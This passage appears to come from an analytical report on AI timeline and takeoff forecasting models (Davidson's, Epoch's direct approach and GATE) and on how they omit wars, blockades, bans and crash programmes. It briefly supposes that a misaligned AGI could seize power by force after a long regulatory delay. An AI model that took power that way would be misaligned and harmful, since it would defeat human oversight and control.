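The war supports the estimate but has little effect on it. Leaving out the munitions would lower the estimate to 20 percent, and chip production would double every 3.5 years instead of every 3.2.

To estimate how fast hardware research could grow, Davidson drew partly on postwar American government programmes. Defence research grew at 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research at 36 percent a year from 1954 to 1966. He would be surprised if chip research grew faster than 35 percent a year, partly because even space research, which started from a small base, grew only slightly faster than that. He also noted that the number of papers about COVID-19 grew almost a hundredfold between January and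 June 2020, which made him more confident that scientists can switch fields quickly.

In arguing for the ramp, Davidson uses both a world war and a pandemic as evidence for faster growth. This is reasonable because he was asking how quickly an industry can expand when demand is enormous. But the same war also destroyed a lot of industry outside the United States, and the ramp includes no comparable loss.

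The model therefore includes government responses to impressive AI as feedback, but only as part of a general surge in investment. A user cannot remove government investment while keeping company investment. The model also does not allow a crash programme to begin for some other reason, such as a border war or an election, while AI is below the 6 percent threshold.

At wake-up, research budgets start growing faster, without the sudden jump seen in most crash programmes. Davidson worries that this makes the model too conservative. Hardware progress depends on the total of all past research, so faster growth in annual budgets takes more than ten years to have its full effect. A one-time jump would help sooner. If total hardware research has been growing at 5 percent a year, it equals about 20 years of spending at the current rate. Doubling the budget for a single year would then raise the total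 by about another 5 percent and FLOP per dollar by about 27 percent, before allowing for duplicated effort and manufacturing delays. That is about a year of hardware progress at the recent pace.

Money alone would do even less to increase the supply of chips. Davidson argues that after wake-up, supply is limited by how fast manufacturers can expand, not by how much buyers will pay. A buyer who wanted $100 billion of AI chips when he was writing could not have got them, since the data-centre revenue of Nvidia, the leading supplier, was only about $10 billion a year. If a government began spending heavily after private investors had woken up, it might mostly drive up prices.

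A crash programme could achieve more by concentrating existing chips. In one of Davidson's scenarios, a single large actor buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and makes the largest training run 100 times bigger. He estimated that developers in 2022 could have enlarged the biggest run by three to four orders of magnitude just by devoting more of the world's chips to it, and that by 2030 the possible increase would shrink to one or two. A crash programme would therefore gain most from pooling chips if it came early. It would also leave later developers less room to scale up in this way, which could make the eventual takeoff slower. But Davidson notes that scaling up early might itself alert the world to AI's potential and bring AGI forward by many years.

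### Delays left to judgement

The model has no comparable mechanism for slowing down. In his summary of its limitations, Davidson lists several frictions and gives his view of which way each would push the result.

| What the model leaves out | Effect of including it |
|---|---|
| Time between developing AI and deploying it | Later AGI and slower takeoff, but faster takeoff if stronger AI meets shorter delays than weaker AI |
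| Time for people to move to tasks AI cannot do | Later AGI |
| Gathering data and building training environments | Slower takeoff if this takes long, faster if it is quick |
| Sudden jumps in capability | Faster takeoff |
| The incentives behind decisions to invest | No direction given |

None of these is a war, a pandemic or a chip embargo. An embargo would be especially hard to add because the model treats the world as one economy with one stock of chips. Moving chips from one country to another would not change that stock, even if it stopped a leading developer from training its next model.

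Regulation comes under the first row. Davidson doesn't expect it to slow the loop much, because AI research and chip manufacturing don't deal directly with customers and so attract fewer rules and less public resistance than uses such as AI in medicine. This argument is reasonable for rules on products, but it doesn't extend to a ban on large training runs, which would apply directly to AI research.

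Davidson adjusted for the frictions manually. He lengthened takeoff by about 30 percent in general, mostly to account for delays in using AI for research, moving workers and gathering data. He also raised the probability of a takeoff of under a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because of possible jumps in capability. His median stayed at three years, but the 10th percentile fell from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the 90th rose from 12.5 to 20.

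This adjustment covers ordinary testing and gradual release. It explicitly excludes unusually large efforts to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months out of fear of catastrophe. Although Davidson calls his final figures all-things-considered, they are therefore conditional on no such slowdown.

The omissions matter more for forecasts of AI's economic impact than for forecasts of its capabilities. The *Takeoff speeds report* separates the two and warns that its measures of economic impact do not account for various possible delays. Regulation and safety concerns could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades. In an extreme case, regulation could prevent almost any economic impact until a misaligned AGI took power by force, and the impact would then be very sudden after a long delay.

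One measure of impact is the time it takes world economic growth to rise from 5 percent a year to 20. In a footnote, Davidson excludes 5 percent growth that comes from recovery after a war or disaster. This is sensible, because an economy that has lost a third of its output can grow very quickly just by reopening factories. But the exclusion only affects how to interpret growth statistics after a disaster, and the simulations include neither the collapse nor the recovery.

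### What the sensitivity tests cover

Davidson tested how much each input affects takeoff speed by moving it from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute requirement for AGI had the greatest effect, followed by the gap between that requirement and the one for AI that can do 20 percent of tasks. Next came the penalty for duplicated effort when many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. He also singled out how much easier research is to automate than other work, how much the tasks still left to humans slow research, and how far extra thinking time can replace training.

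None of the seven is a growth rate for investment. A shock to investment could still matter, because the test's results depend on the range of values tried. Davidson would be surprised if world chip production grew by less than 10 percent or more than 40 percent a year after wake-up, but a blockade of Taiwan could make it shrink.

The 10,000 random simulations have the same restriction. For most inputs, Davidson drew values evenly on a logarithmic scale between the conservative and aggressive ends, which cannot produce zero or negative growth. He linked the draws, so a simulation with slow growth in software investment tends to have slow growth in hardware investment too. Like a shock, this can slow several inputs at once, but each draw lasts for the whole simulation, as in Epoch's interactive model.

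The compute requirement can move the date far more than any of this. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ FLOP to 10³¹, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033. Doubling the assumed returns to software research brings AGI about three years closer. A later update of the model raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5× to 12× a year and cut the requirement to about 10³² FLOP. It puts full automation around 2030, again without changing how the model treats outside events.

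### An invasion of Taiwan, added by a reviewer

One published review of the model does add a war, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The reviewer accepts the loop but argues for later dates on five independent grounds. The invasion is one, and the other four concern AI and economics: training data may get worse, current methods may not produce abstract reasoning, automation may raise output less than Davidson expects, and research may suffer more from duplicated effort.

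The reviewer estimates that an invasion would set timelines back by 20 months, the time another manufacturer would need to catch up with TSMC. The reviewer bases the probability of an invasion partly on an April 2023 survey, in which international relations scholars gave an average chance of almost 24 percent that China would attack within a year. The other source is the prediction website Metaculus, where forecasts of a full-scale invasion were 30 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2035.

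This is close to a shock term, with a probability and a size that a reader can change. Multiplying 40 percent by 20 months gives an average delay of eight months. The review's argument about duplicated effort delays full automation much more, from 2040 to 2045 under the default settings, although a commenter who tried other settings got a delay of only two or three years.

The 20-month figure is probably too low if a war does more than remove TSMC's technical lead. Rivals would need time to build capacity as well as to match TSMC's technology, possibly with damaged supply chains. Another commenter replied that new American factories would make Taiwan less critical after about five years. That may still prove right, but the dependence on TSMC had not ended by 2026.

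Davidson encouraged the reviewer to publish and agreed with many of the points, so his reply focused on those he disputed. Much of the exchange was about synthetic data and whether larger models would learn to reason abstractly. He also argued that newcomers to the field can offset some of the duplicated effort, and that investment in AI can rise without economic growth if AI takes a larger share of output. The point about investment suggests why an ordinary recession might do little damage in his model. It applies much less to a blockade that stops chip production, because more spending can't replace the missing chips.

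### Stand-ins for a shock

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced an online playground where users can set the model's inputs. Several of these inputs could at least roughly represent an outside event.

| Event | Nearest input | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Taiwan's chip factories | Slower growth in chip production, or a longer wait between designing a chip and making it | The sudden drop and the later recovery |
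| Ban on large training runs | A lower ceiling on the share of the world's computing power in one run | A fixed limit in FLOP, since a constant share allows bigger runs every year |
| Pandemic | Slower growth in labour or productivity | The return to normal |
| Crash programme | A lower threshold for wake-up, or faster growth after it | A jump in spending, and a cause other than better AI |

The model can approximate a crash programme better than the other events, because wake-up already switches growth from slow to fast. Lowering the wake-up threshold from 6 percent to 2 percent would be a fair way to represent governments that act early. The model has no switch from fast growth back to slow.

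A user who wants to model a blockade therefore has to choose a permanently lower growth rate, which can be badly misleading. Suppose chip production would otherwise grow at 22 percent a year. If a blockade stopped growth for two years and growth then resumed at the old rate, production 20 years later would be about a third lower than without the blockade. Halving the growth rate for the whole period would leave production almost 90 percent lower, even though it would reduce production less than the blockade in the first two years.

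## Epoch's direct approach

Cotra's compute requirement rests on comparisons with brains and evolution. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, derived one from measurements of language models. Their 2023 paper, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, estimates how much training compute would make a model's writing hard to tell from an expert's over a long stretch of text. Barnett called this the direct approach because it derives the requirement directly from scaling laws.

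The method assumes that if expert judges can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example of a software project that could have come from either an expert programmer or an AI. The converse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go superbly in a style no human would use. Imitating experts is therefore sufficient for competence but may take more compute than necessary, so the compute it needs is a soft upper bound on what transformative AI (TAI) requires.

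### From prediction error to compute

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. Barnett and Besiroglu use a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. E is the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as developers scale up. Their sum, the reducible loss, equals the average evidence that each token would give a perfect judge trying to work out whether a human or the model wrote the text. This leads to the central formula:

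tokens needed to spot the model = slowdown × evidence required / reducible loss

How much evidence a judge needs depends on how sure the judge wants to be. A judge who starts with even odds and wants 90 percent confidence needs about 1.8 units of evidence, measured on the same scale as the loss. The slowdown is how many times more text a human expert needs than a perfect judge. Barnett and Besiroglu use chess as an example. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program would pass as a grandmaster in almost any single game, because most games are shorter.

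Under Epoch's central values, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the largest by early 2023, leaves a reducible loss of roughly 0.14. A perfect judge would then need 13 tokens to tell the model's text from a human's. A human expert would need 53 times as many by Epoch's median estimate (the "slowdown"), or about 680 tokens, which is one page. Epoch's range for scientific work centres on about 21,000 tokens, and a model would need about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP of training to stay convincing for that long. Reducible loss falls so slowly that making the convincing text ten times longer takes about three million times as much compute.

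Errors in the inputs grow just as steeply. Epoch polled its staff on the slowdown and got a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Across that range alone, the compute requirement varies by more than nine orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed narrowing the range with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop once they were 90 percent sure who wrote it. They also suggested testing the method on chess and Go, where the compute that developers needed is known. Barnett wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that the framework would most likely be useless for forecasting TAI, though he thought existing models were probably worse.

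### The interactive model

Epoch then built the three-factor timeline model introduced at the start, using the direct approach to set the threshold. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch moves every value closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude. This lowers 5 × 10³⁴ to about 10³². Epoch also reduces the probability of requirements that past training runs had already met without producing TAI, which raises the low end of the estimate.

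The remaining inputs had these defaults after an update in October 2023.

| Input | Default (80 percent range where given) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $61 million in 2023, growing 146% to 246% a year | Trend across all significant training runs |
| Highest share of world output spent on one run | 0.0137% to 1.46% | Epoch's tentative judgement |
| Growth of world output | 0.4% to 4.75% a year | OECD projection to 2060 |
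| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2023, rising with chip speed | Past trend and a staff poll on specialized chips |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, before an adjustment for differences between fields | Study of computer vision and staff polls |

With these defaults, the model gives a 57 percent chance of TAI by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. The median is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084.

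A simplified calculation gives a date close to that median. Spending grows by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year at the middle of its range. Hardware adds 0.17 if it improves at the rate Epoch now measures. Algorithms add about 0.27, because the expected rate of progress towards TAI in the published specification is about two-thirds of the rate in computer vision. The largest affordable training run in 2023 was about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so effective compute would reach 10³² FLOP in about 2030. Without the five-sevenths rule, it would reach that level in about 2036, because spending would hit its ceiling first.

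### Whether the ranges cover disruption

Nothing in the documentation suggests that these wide distributions allow for wars or bans. Every range comes from a historical trend, an economic projection or a guess about technology, and none of the explanations mentions a war, ban, pandemic or crash programme. Epoch AI describes the result as what happens if current trends continue and warns that it is not the authors' all-things-considered view.

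At the bottom of Epoch's 80 percent range, spending still multiplies by about 2.5 every year. If the distribution has the same bell shape as in the published specification, the chance of drawing zero growth is below one in a million. The earlier range was 34 to 91 percent a year. Epoch raised it because it had decided to track all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. Measured in orders of magnitude, the new range is about as wide as the old one. In the simplified run, this choice of dataset brings TAI forward by almost three years.

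World output has a wider range, but it doesn't represent disasters either. The specification cuts the distribution off at a decline of 1 percent a year, so no simulated year can be as bad as 2020, when the pandemic shrank the world economy by about 3 percent. Each simulated future also keeps a single growth rate, so in roughly one in 20 the economy shrinks every year until 2100, and none has a slump followed by a recovery.

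The model's hardware assumptions would mislead someone trying to add a blockade of Taiwan. The model fixes the price of a top chip at $5,000, so a shortage can't raise it, and it doesn't limit how many chips a developer can buy. It also assumes that buyers keep chips longer when new ones improve more slowly. A chip lasts three years if chip speed rises 30 percent a year, and 12 years if progress stops. A user who represented the loss of Taiwan's factories by setting chip progress to zero would therefore make each dollar buy four times as much compute. That result is reasonable if chips stop improving while factories keep making them, but quite wrong if the industry has lost its main foundry.

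The model does not include crash programmes as events, but its projected spending soon reaches a similar scale. The median spending ceiling is about $165 billion for one training run, and the middle path reaches roughly $100 billion by 2030, a share of US output comparable to that spent in the peak year of the Manhattan Project. An earlier crash programme could still exceed the projection. In mid-2023 Barnett guessed that the US government could carry out a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2024. That is about ten times what the simplified run of the model allows for that year, or a little over a year ahead at the model's rate of growth. He thought 10²⁹ FLOP within four years was implausible even with government money, because manufacturers would first have to make far more chips.

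### Barnett's adjustment

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett used his own judgment to account for the events the model omits. As of May 2023, he believed TAI would probably arrive within 15 years, or by 2038, if no substantial delay or large disaster intervened. His unconditional median, which allowed for regulation, other delays and errors in the model, was about 20 years away. He had originally written 20 to 30 years. The distribution published with the essay reaches 50 percent in 2045.

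These dates refer to a later event than the interactive model's dates do. Barnett defines TAI as arriving when world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent, or when fewer than a billion humans remain alive. Measuring from the previous peak prevents a rebound after a war from counting as TAI. A nuclear war that killed enough people would still meet the population condition, though Barnett clearly meant harm caused by AI.

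Transforming the economy also takes far more chips than training one model. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI hardware in the world in 2023 could have run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers, even with software as efficient as the brain. A chip factory takes around three years to build, so losing factories could delay Barnett's TAI even after someone had trained the necessary model. The interactive model cannot represent this delay.

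The adjustment is five to seven years if Barnett's conditional median was 15 years. The original wording implied five to 15 years. Since "probably" suggests better than even odds by 2038, his conditional median may have been earlier than that. In discussion of the essay, Barnett said that Davidson's model gave about 2032 with inputs close to his own, and that he had added about four years because robots were still unimpressive. Starting from the resulting date of 2036, the adjustment is about nine years.

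Barnett's unconditional distribution, which allows for delays, implies about a 40 percent chance of TAI by 2038, compared with more than 50 percent without delays. The allowance therefore cuts the probability of TAI by that year by at least a fifth. This is a substantial reduction, but removing the five-sevenths rule, which is only a rough correction for an upper bound, shifts the simplified run by about six years.

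Barnett was unusually explicit about what his conditional forecast left out: coordinated delays, substantial regulation, wars between great powers, other large catastrophes not caused by AI, and a global depression. But he gave no separate probability or duration for any of these, so a reader can't vary one and see how the date changes. The allowance also includes doubt about the model itself. Every event he named would push the date back, although he had considered what a government could do if it suddenly made AI a priority.

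One critic tested the adjustment by comparing two forecasts. Barnett's first distribution gave only a 2 percent chance of TAI by 2030, while a version of Davidson's model with a lower compute requirement gave 28 percent for full automation. The critic argued that shocks couldn't explain so large a difference, because if the chance of no serious disruption was at least 20 percent, the forecast should be at least 20 percent of 28 percent, or 5.6 percent. Barnett partly agreed, saying that he should have put the figure at 3 to 6 percent and that the plotting tool had made early years awkward to draw. The published figure is now 18 percent. By the critic's arithmetic, no allowance for delays can lower a forecast below the model's probability multiplied by the chance of no serious disruption.

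### Since 2023

By March 2025 Barnett was explaining a similar gap differently. In a podcast with Ege Erdil, a colleague at Epoch who had longer timelines, he estimated that AI capable of driving 30 percent annual growth was 10 to 15 years away, or perhaps sooner, and that the growth itself was about 20 years away or slightly more. His date for explosive growth had therefore stayed at around 2045 or moved a little later. His reason for the gap was that even if AI matched humans at everything, he was only 70 to 80 percent sure such growth would follow. At 75 percent, the chance of having the capability must reach two-thirds before the chance of the growth reaches one-half, so the median date for the growth is later even without a war or ban.

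Barnett and Besiroglu have since left Epoch. In April 2025 they and Erdil announced Mechanize, a company that builds training environments and tests for automating work (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They estimated their potential market, the wages of the world's workers, at around $60 trillion a year. Barnett therefore had a commercial interest in automation when he made his later forecasts, although predicting a 20-year wait for explosive growth does little to promote the company.

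Epoch switched off the model's interactive controls in March 2024, and newer measurements have superseded its inputs. At the recent rates used in the opening worked example, spending growth is at the top of the 2023 range and algorithmic progress is 3× a year, compared with about 1.8× in the simplified run. With those rates and the requirement still at 10³² FLOP, the crossing comes earlier, in about 2028.

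Epoch now also tracks the supply of computing power, which the 2023 model did not limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6×. A blockade would affect this supply first. In GATE, Epoch's next timeline model, the economy has to build and pay for its stock of chips.

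## Epoch's GATE model

Epoch released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, in March 2025. It combines a compute-based forecast of AI with the kind of growth model economists use to study saving and investment. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the equations, and an online version of the model lets anyone change the inputs.

With the default inputs, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's creators, call this extremely unlikely. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own expectations, and considers them most useful for showing broad patterns. For example, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that even under conservative assumptions, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most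 tasks within two decades.

GATE includes a cost for expanding the stock of chips quickly, so a user can calculate how much harder it would be to add chips after a war destroyed some. But the model's decision-maker knows the whole future, so the war could not come as a surprise.

### From chips to output and back

GATE has three modules that form a loop. In the compute module, the economy spends money on chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. The returns to chip research come from Davidson's estimates. Better chips help only once they are bought, while better algorithms immediately get more out of every chip already installed. Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI posted, called this difference critical and knew of no earlier work that had modelled it. The difference also matters for shocks, because an attack on data centres would destroy chips but leave the algorithms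 intact.

The automation module converts the size of the largest training run into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can perform. The model starts with about 10 percent of tasks automated. By default, that share stays the same until effective training compute reaches about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. Each factor of ten beyond that adds roughly 15 percentage points, until AI can perform every task at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. Epoch took the 10³⁶·⁵ requirement from Cotra's report.

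In GATE, training can fall short of that figure by up to 2.5 orders of magnitude if developers let the trained model compute for longer on each task. A training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP would therefore be enough for full automation, although the hardest tasks would be very expensive to run.

The remaining compute runs "digital workers", and the production module combines them with people, buildings and machines to produce output. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that AI can't yet perform limit total output. The economy consumes some of its output and invests the rest, partly in more AI.

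Ryan Greenblatt, who also reviewed the model for Epoch, thought it did a better job than earlier takeoff models, including Davidson's, of capturing how companies earn money from automation and spend it on chip factories. Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, while GATE calculates the investment that would give people the most consumption over the long run.

### One plan for 160 years

An imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, makes all of GATE's investment decisions on behalf of the whole world. The planner tries to make this sum as large as possible:

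V = Σ e^(−(β − g)t) × u(c)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, and u(c) is the benefit people get from it, which rises more slowly as they get richer. β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5 percent a year by default, and g is population growth.

Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and splits compute between training AI and running it. These choices amount to five independent numbers a year. Erdil and colleagues solve the model over 160 years, so a complete plan has 800 numbers. The program starts with a guess, calculates V, and repeatedly adjusts all 800 numbers to increase V. When the improvements become negligible, it reports the first 80 years.

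The planner therefore makes its 2025 and 2060 decisions in the same calculation. If chips will be extremely valuable in ten years, the planner starts building them now. By default, investors have what Epoch AI calls "complete certainty over the future path of automation".

Suppose a user wants to model an attack that destroys half of the world's AI chips in 2035. The user could write the loss into the equation for that year, but the computer would then account for the attack when choosing the decisions for 2025. The result would describe an attack that everyone expected, with ten years for the planner to prepare. The planner might shift money from chips to algorithms, or train its largest models before the attack, since a trained model survives as long as someone keeps a copy.

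To model a surprise such as a war, the user has to solve GATE twice. The first solution contains no war and runs until the end of 2034. The user then halves the stock of chips and solves again from 2035, with the altered figures as starting values. The planner reacts to the loss but has not prepared for it. This is a respectable way to study a shock, but the probability of war still plays no part in it, and in the second solution the planner again treats a future without shocks as certain.

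Real investors are somewhere between these cases. They may think an attack on Taiwan has a 20 percent chance and spread their factories across several countries as a precaution. Unlike Barro's model, GATE does not include such precautions.

Erdil and colleagues considered solving the model repeatedly for a different purpose. One optional part of GATE, the research wedge, makes the planner underestimate how much research will achieve. The planner makes a single plan for the whole simulation from this underestimate and sticks to it, even as research turns out better than expected. The planner could instead correct its estimate and plan again every year, but *GATE* describes this as much more computationally demanding, and the released version does not do it.

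The online version is also awkward for modelling a war that starts several years from now, because its simulations begin in 2025. A user could copy a later year's values from one run into the next, but according to the ranges in the paper, the largest training run at the start can be at most 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only four times the default. The starting labour force can be no smaller than 3.4 billion, compared with a default of 3.6 billion, so the worst pandemic a user could enter would remove about 6 percent of workers.

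### The price of replacing lost chips

GATE tracks the world's stock of AI computing power, Q, measured in FLOP a year. H is the computing power that a dollar buys when nobody is in a hurry. The stock changes according to

change in Q = i × H − δ × Q

where δ is depreciation, 30 percent a year by default, and i is what the new chips would cost without any adjustment costs. The actual bill, I, is higher:

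I = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(a × i × H / Q + 1)^χ − 1]

The exponent χ controls how steeply costs rise, and a is the time over which the industry can comfortably expand. By default, χ is 4 and a is two years. Epoch based the value of a on a study of 635 chip factory projects, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The value of χ is more of a judgement. Epoch used 2 for ordinary capital and assumed that costs rise much more steeply for chips, because their supply chain depends on specialized equipment and materials.

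The formula becomes simpler if x stands for the year's new chips as a share of the existing stock. With the defaults, the bill divided by the frictionless price is

[(2x + 1)⁴ − 1] / 8x

| New chips in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost relative to the frictionless price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30%, just enough to offset depreciation | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
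| 200% | 39 times |

If the chips added in one year equal the existing stock, x is 1 and the cost is (3⁴ − 1) / 8, or 10 times the frictionless price. If an attack first destroys half the stock, the same number of new chips is twice what remains. Then x is 2 and the cost is (5⁴ − 1) / 16, or 39 times the frictionless price, so the same chips cost 3.9 times as much as before the attack.

Under GATE's starting values, the 10²⁸ FLOP a year available for running AI would cost $10 billion at the frictionless price, if it is treated as the whole stock. Doubling that stock in a year would cost $100 billion, and adding the same number of chips after the attack would cost $390 billion.

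The effect is milder if the budget is fixed. The default investment of $200 billion a year would buy chips equal to 1.28 times the original stock in peacetime and 0.81 times after the attack, or 37 percent fewer. After depreciation, the world's computing power would end the year 16 percent above its level before the attack, whereas without the attack it would have nearly doubled.

The steep costs also limit crash programmes. With the same starting values, spending ten times as much in a single year would buy only about twice as many chips. A government in a hurry would gain more by taking over existing chips, as in Davidson's scenario where a single actor pools the world's supply. GATE can't represent that gain because its planner already controls every chip.

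A more serious problem for Taiwan scenarios is that the equation bases costs on the number of chips already installed, and GATE has no separate quantity for the factories that make them. If missiles hit American data centres but not the Taiwanese foundry, new chips would become much more expensive in the model, even though the foundry could make as many as before. If the foundry burned down and the data centres survived, Q would not change, so new chips would cost the same in the model despite the lost production capacity.

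A user can partly correct this by raising the adjustment timescale. At four years, the top of the range, doubling the stock costs 39 times the frictionless price, even if no chips are destroyed. But the higher timescale applies in every year, whereas the chip industry would eventually rebuild.

GATE is better at representing what happens to existing chips when new ones stop arriving. In the model, the stock would fall by 30 percent in the first year, a loss that none of the simpler models includes. This rate is based mainly on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. It may be too high for a blockade, because many of the replacement processors installed in Titan in 2017 lasted more than three years. Another reason is that the rate also reflects owners retiring old chips when better ones appear, which they would have less reason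 to do if they could not buy new chips.

Even with no new chips, effective compute would grow at first. Algorithms in GATE initially improve by 70 percent a year, so after one year the remaining 70 percent of chips, running algorithms 1.7 times as efficient, would provide about a fifth more effective compute. Algorithmic progress in the model depends on research spending and does not require more chips for experiments. This assumption is probably too optimistic, given the evidence that some algorithmic gains appear only when developers keep scaling up.

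### Uncertainty about how much AI can automate

An optional module makes the planner uncertain about the maximum share of tasks that AI can ever perform. The user lists several possible ceilings and gives each a probability, and the planner invests to get the best average result across them. The possibilities look identical until AI reaches one of the ceilings. If automation goes past it, the planner rules that ceiling out and revises the plan.

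In an example from Epoch AI, investors start with a 50 percent chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it can automate at most 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it can automate everything. Once AI automates more than half of all tasks, the first possibility is ruled out, and Epoch divides its 50 percent equally between the other two, giving 55 and 45 percent. The paper's formula instead divides it in proportion to their original probabilities, giving 60 and 40 percent. The difference is small, but it would help users to know which rule the software follows.

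In this module, the true ceiling on automation is always the highest one on the list. Investors may worry that AI will stall at half of all tasks, but it never does, so any surprise is that AI can automate more than they expected.

Doubt about automation does make the planner more cautious. When Potlogea and Ho combined this module with the research wedge and had investors assume a 50 percent chance that AI would stall at 30 percent of tasks, initial AI investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. The wedge alone had barely changed investment, so most of the reduction depended on adding uncertainty.

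The planner remains certain about everything else, including the compute that each task requires, the cost of chips, the returns to research and the absence of wars and new laws. The same method could handle a war, because the module already keeps a separate plan for each set of possibilities that the evidence has not ruled out. A programmer could add plans for futures with and without a blockade, but the calculation would grow quickly if the blockade could begin in any year, since each starting year would need its own plan.

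### Caps on training and taxes on chips

Erdil and colleagues present policy analysis as one of GATE's uses. They write that users can cap large training runs "to mimic regulatory constraints on advanced AI" or tax hardware purchases to slow the growth of compute. They also suggest using the research wedge to represent taxes or subsidies on AI research.

The public version's documentation describes only one of these three controls, the research wedge. The parameter list has no cap on training runs and no hardware tax. Someone who can edit the code might well be able to add them, but ordinary users have to find substitutes.

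| Policy | Nearest public control | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware tax | Lower starting FLOP per dollar | Wastes the money that a tax would collect |
| Cap on training runs | Lower ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can automate | Applies for the whole simulation |
| Cap on all computing | Physical compute limit | Too high to matter before full automation |

Epoch designed the physical compute limit to represent the heat that the Earth can safely get rid of. Its lowest setting is 8.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP a year. Full automation needs a training run of only about 10³⁰ physical FLOP with the most efficient algorithms that the default settings allow, so even the lowest limit would not prevent it.

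The substitute for a training cap works better, and users can calculate it from the model's equations. Suppose a treaty permanently limits training to 10²⁷ physical FLOP. The model assumes by default that algorithms can become at most 10,000 times more efficient than in 2025, so the largest legal run would eventually amount to 10³¹ effective FLOP. Longer computation on each task could make the resulting AI as capable as one trained with 10³³·⁵ effective FLOP. That is three orders of magnitude above the point where automation begins, so AI could perform about 55 percent of tasks. A user can enter 55 percent in the uncertainty module as the only possible ceiling on automation.

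A cap on training alone would therefore still allow a lot of automation in GATE. Potlogea and Ho found that growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. But the hardest tasks within reach would take up to 100,000 times as much computing as they would with a larger trained model. The cap would also apply from the start of the simulation and never end, so it can't represent a ten-year ban or one that governments adopt only after AI has begun to alarm them.

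Golub thought the single planner limited the policy questions that GATE could be used to study. He recommended adding taxes and subsidies on investment, which he thought would be easy and could matter for timelines. He also pointed out that AI research can have harmful side effects, including political instability and the loss of control over weapons, so society might benefit from slowing it down. GATE does not include these harms, so any cap would be a pure loss in the model.

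### Limitations the paper names

Erdil and colleagues are candid about the model's gaps. The table lists those most relevant to the timing of AI and its effects.

| What GATE leaves out or simplifies | Likely effect, according to the paper |
|---|---|
| Progress in technology other than AI | Growth estimates may be too low |
| The supply, quality and cost of training data | Automation may come later than predicted |
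| Differences among kinds of algorithmic progress | Automation could come earlier or later |
| Competition and strategy among AI companies | The pace of progress may be wrong, in either direction |
| Rules that keep AI out of occupations such as law | Slower growth |
| Energy and the capacity to make advanced chips | Could substantially change when and how far AI spreads |

Erdil and colleagues do not mention wars, pandemics or embargoes in their limitations section. The closest item is chip-making capacity, which they list with energy among their suggestions for future work. They describe both as constraints on growth that rising costs may not fully capture. A model with a separate equation for chip factories would be far better suited to simulating a blockade, even if it was built to study ordinary bottlenecks.

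The regulation they mention is also narrower than a ban on AI development. A rule that only humans may serve as judges would reserve some tasks for humans while developers trained ever larger models. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects more broadly that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions and the chance that people lose control of AI.

GATE holds productivity outside AI constant, so it has no steady background growth that a recession could interrupt. Population grows at a fixed rate, and output otherwise depends on the stocks of capital and chips and on the tasks AI can do. A user could start the model with less capital to represent the aftermath of a world war, but would have no direct way to simulate a financial crisis that left factories idle.

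### A default run that resembles mobilization

With the default inputs, GATE's optimal AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, or about 24 percent of world output. That share is about 60 times the Manhattan Project's share of American output in its peak year, and more than twice Davidson's cap on world spending on compute. Investment is this high from the start because GATE's optimization takes into account that full automation will eventually replace labour worth about $50 trillion a year.

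In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin each gave growth that large in 2027 about a one in a thousand chance. Benzell joked that the easiest way to achieve it would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026, so that the recovery would count as growth. Davidson excluded such recoveries from his measures of growth for this reason.

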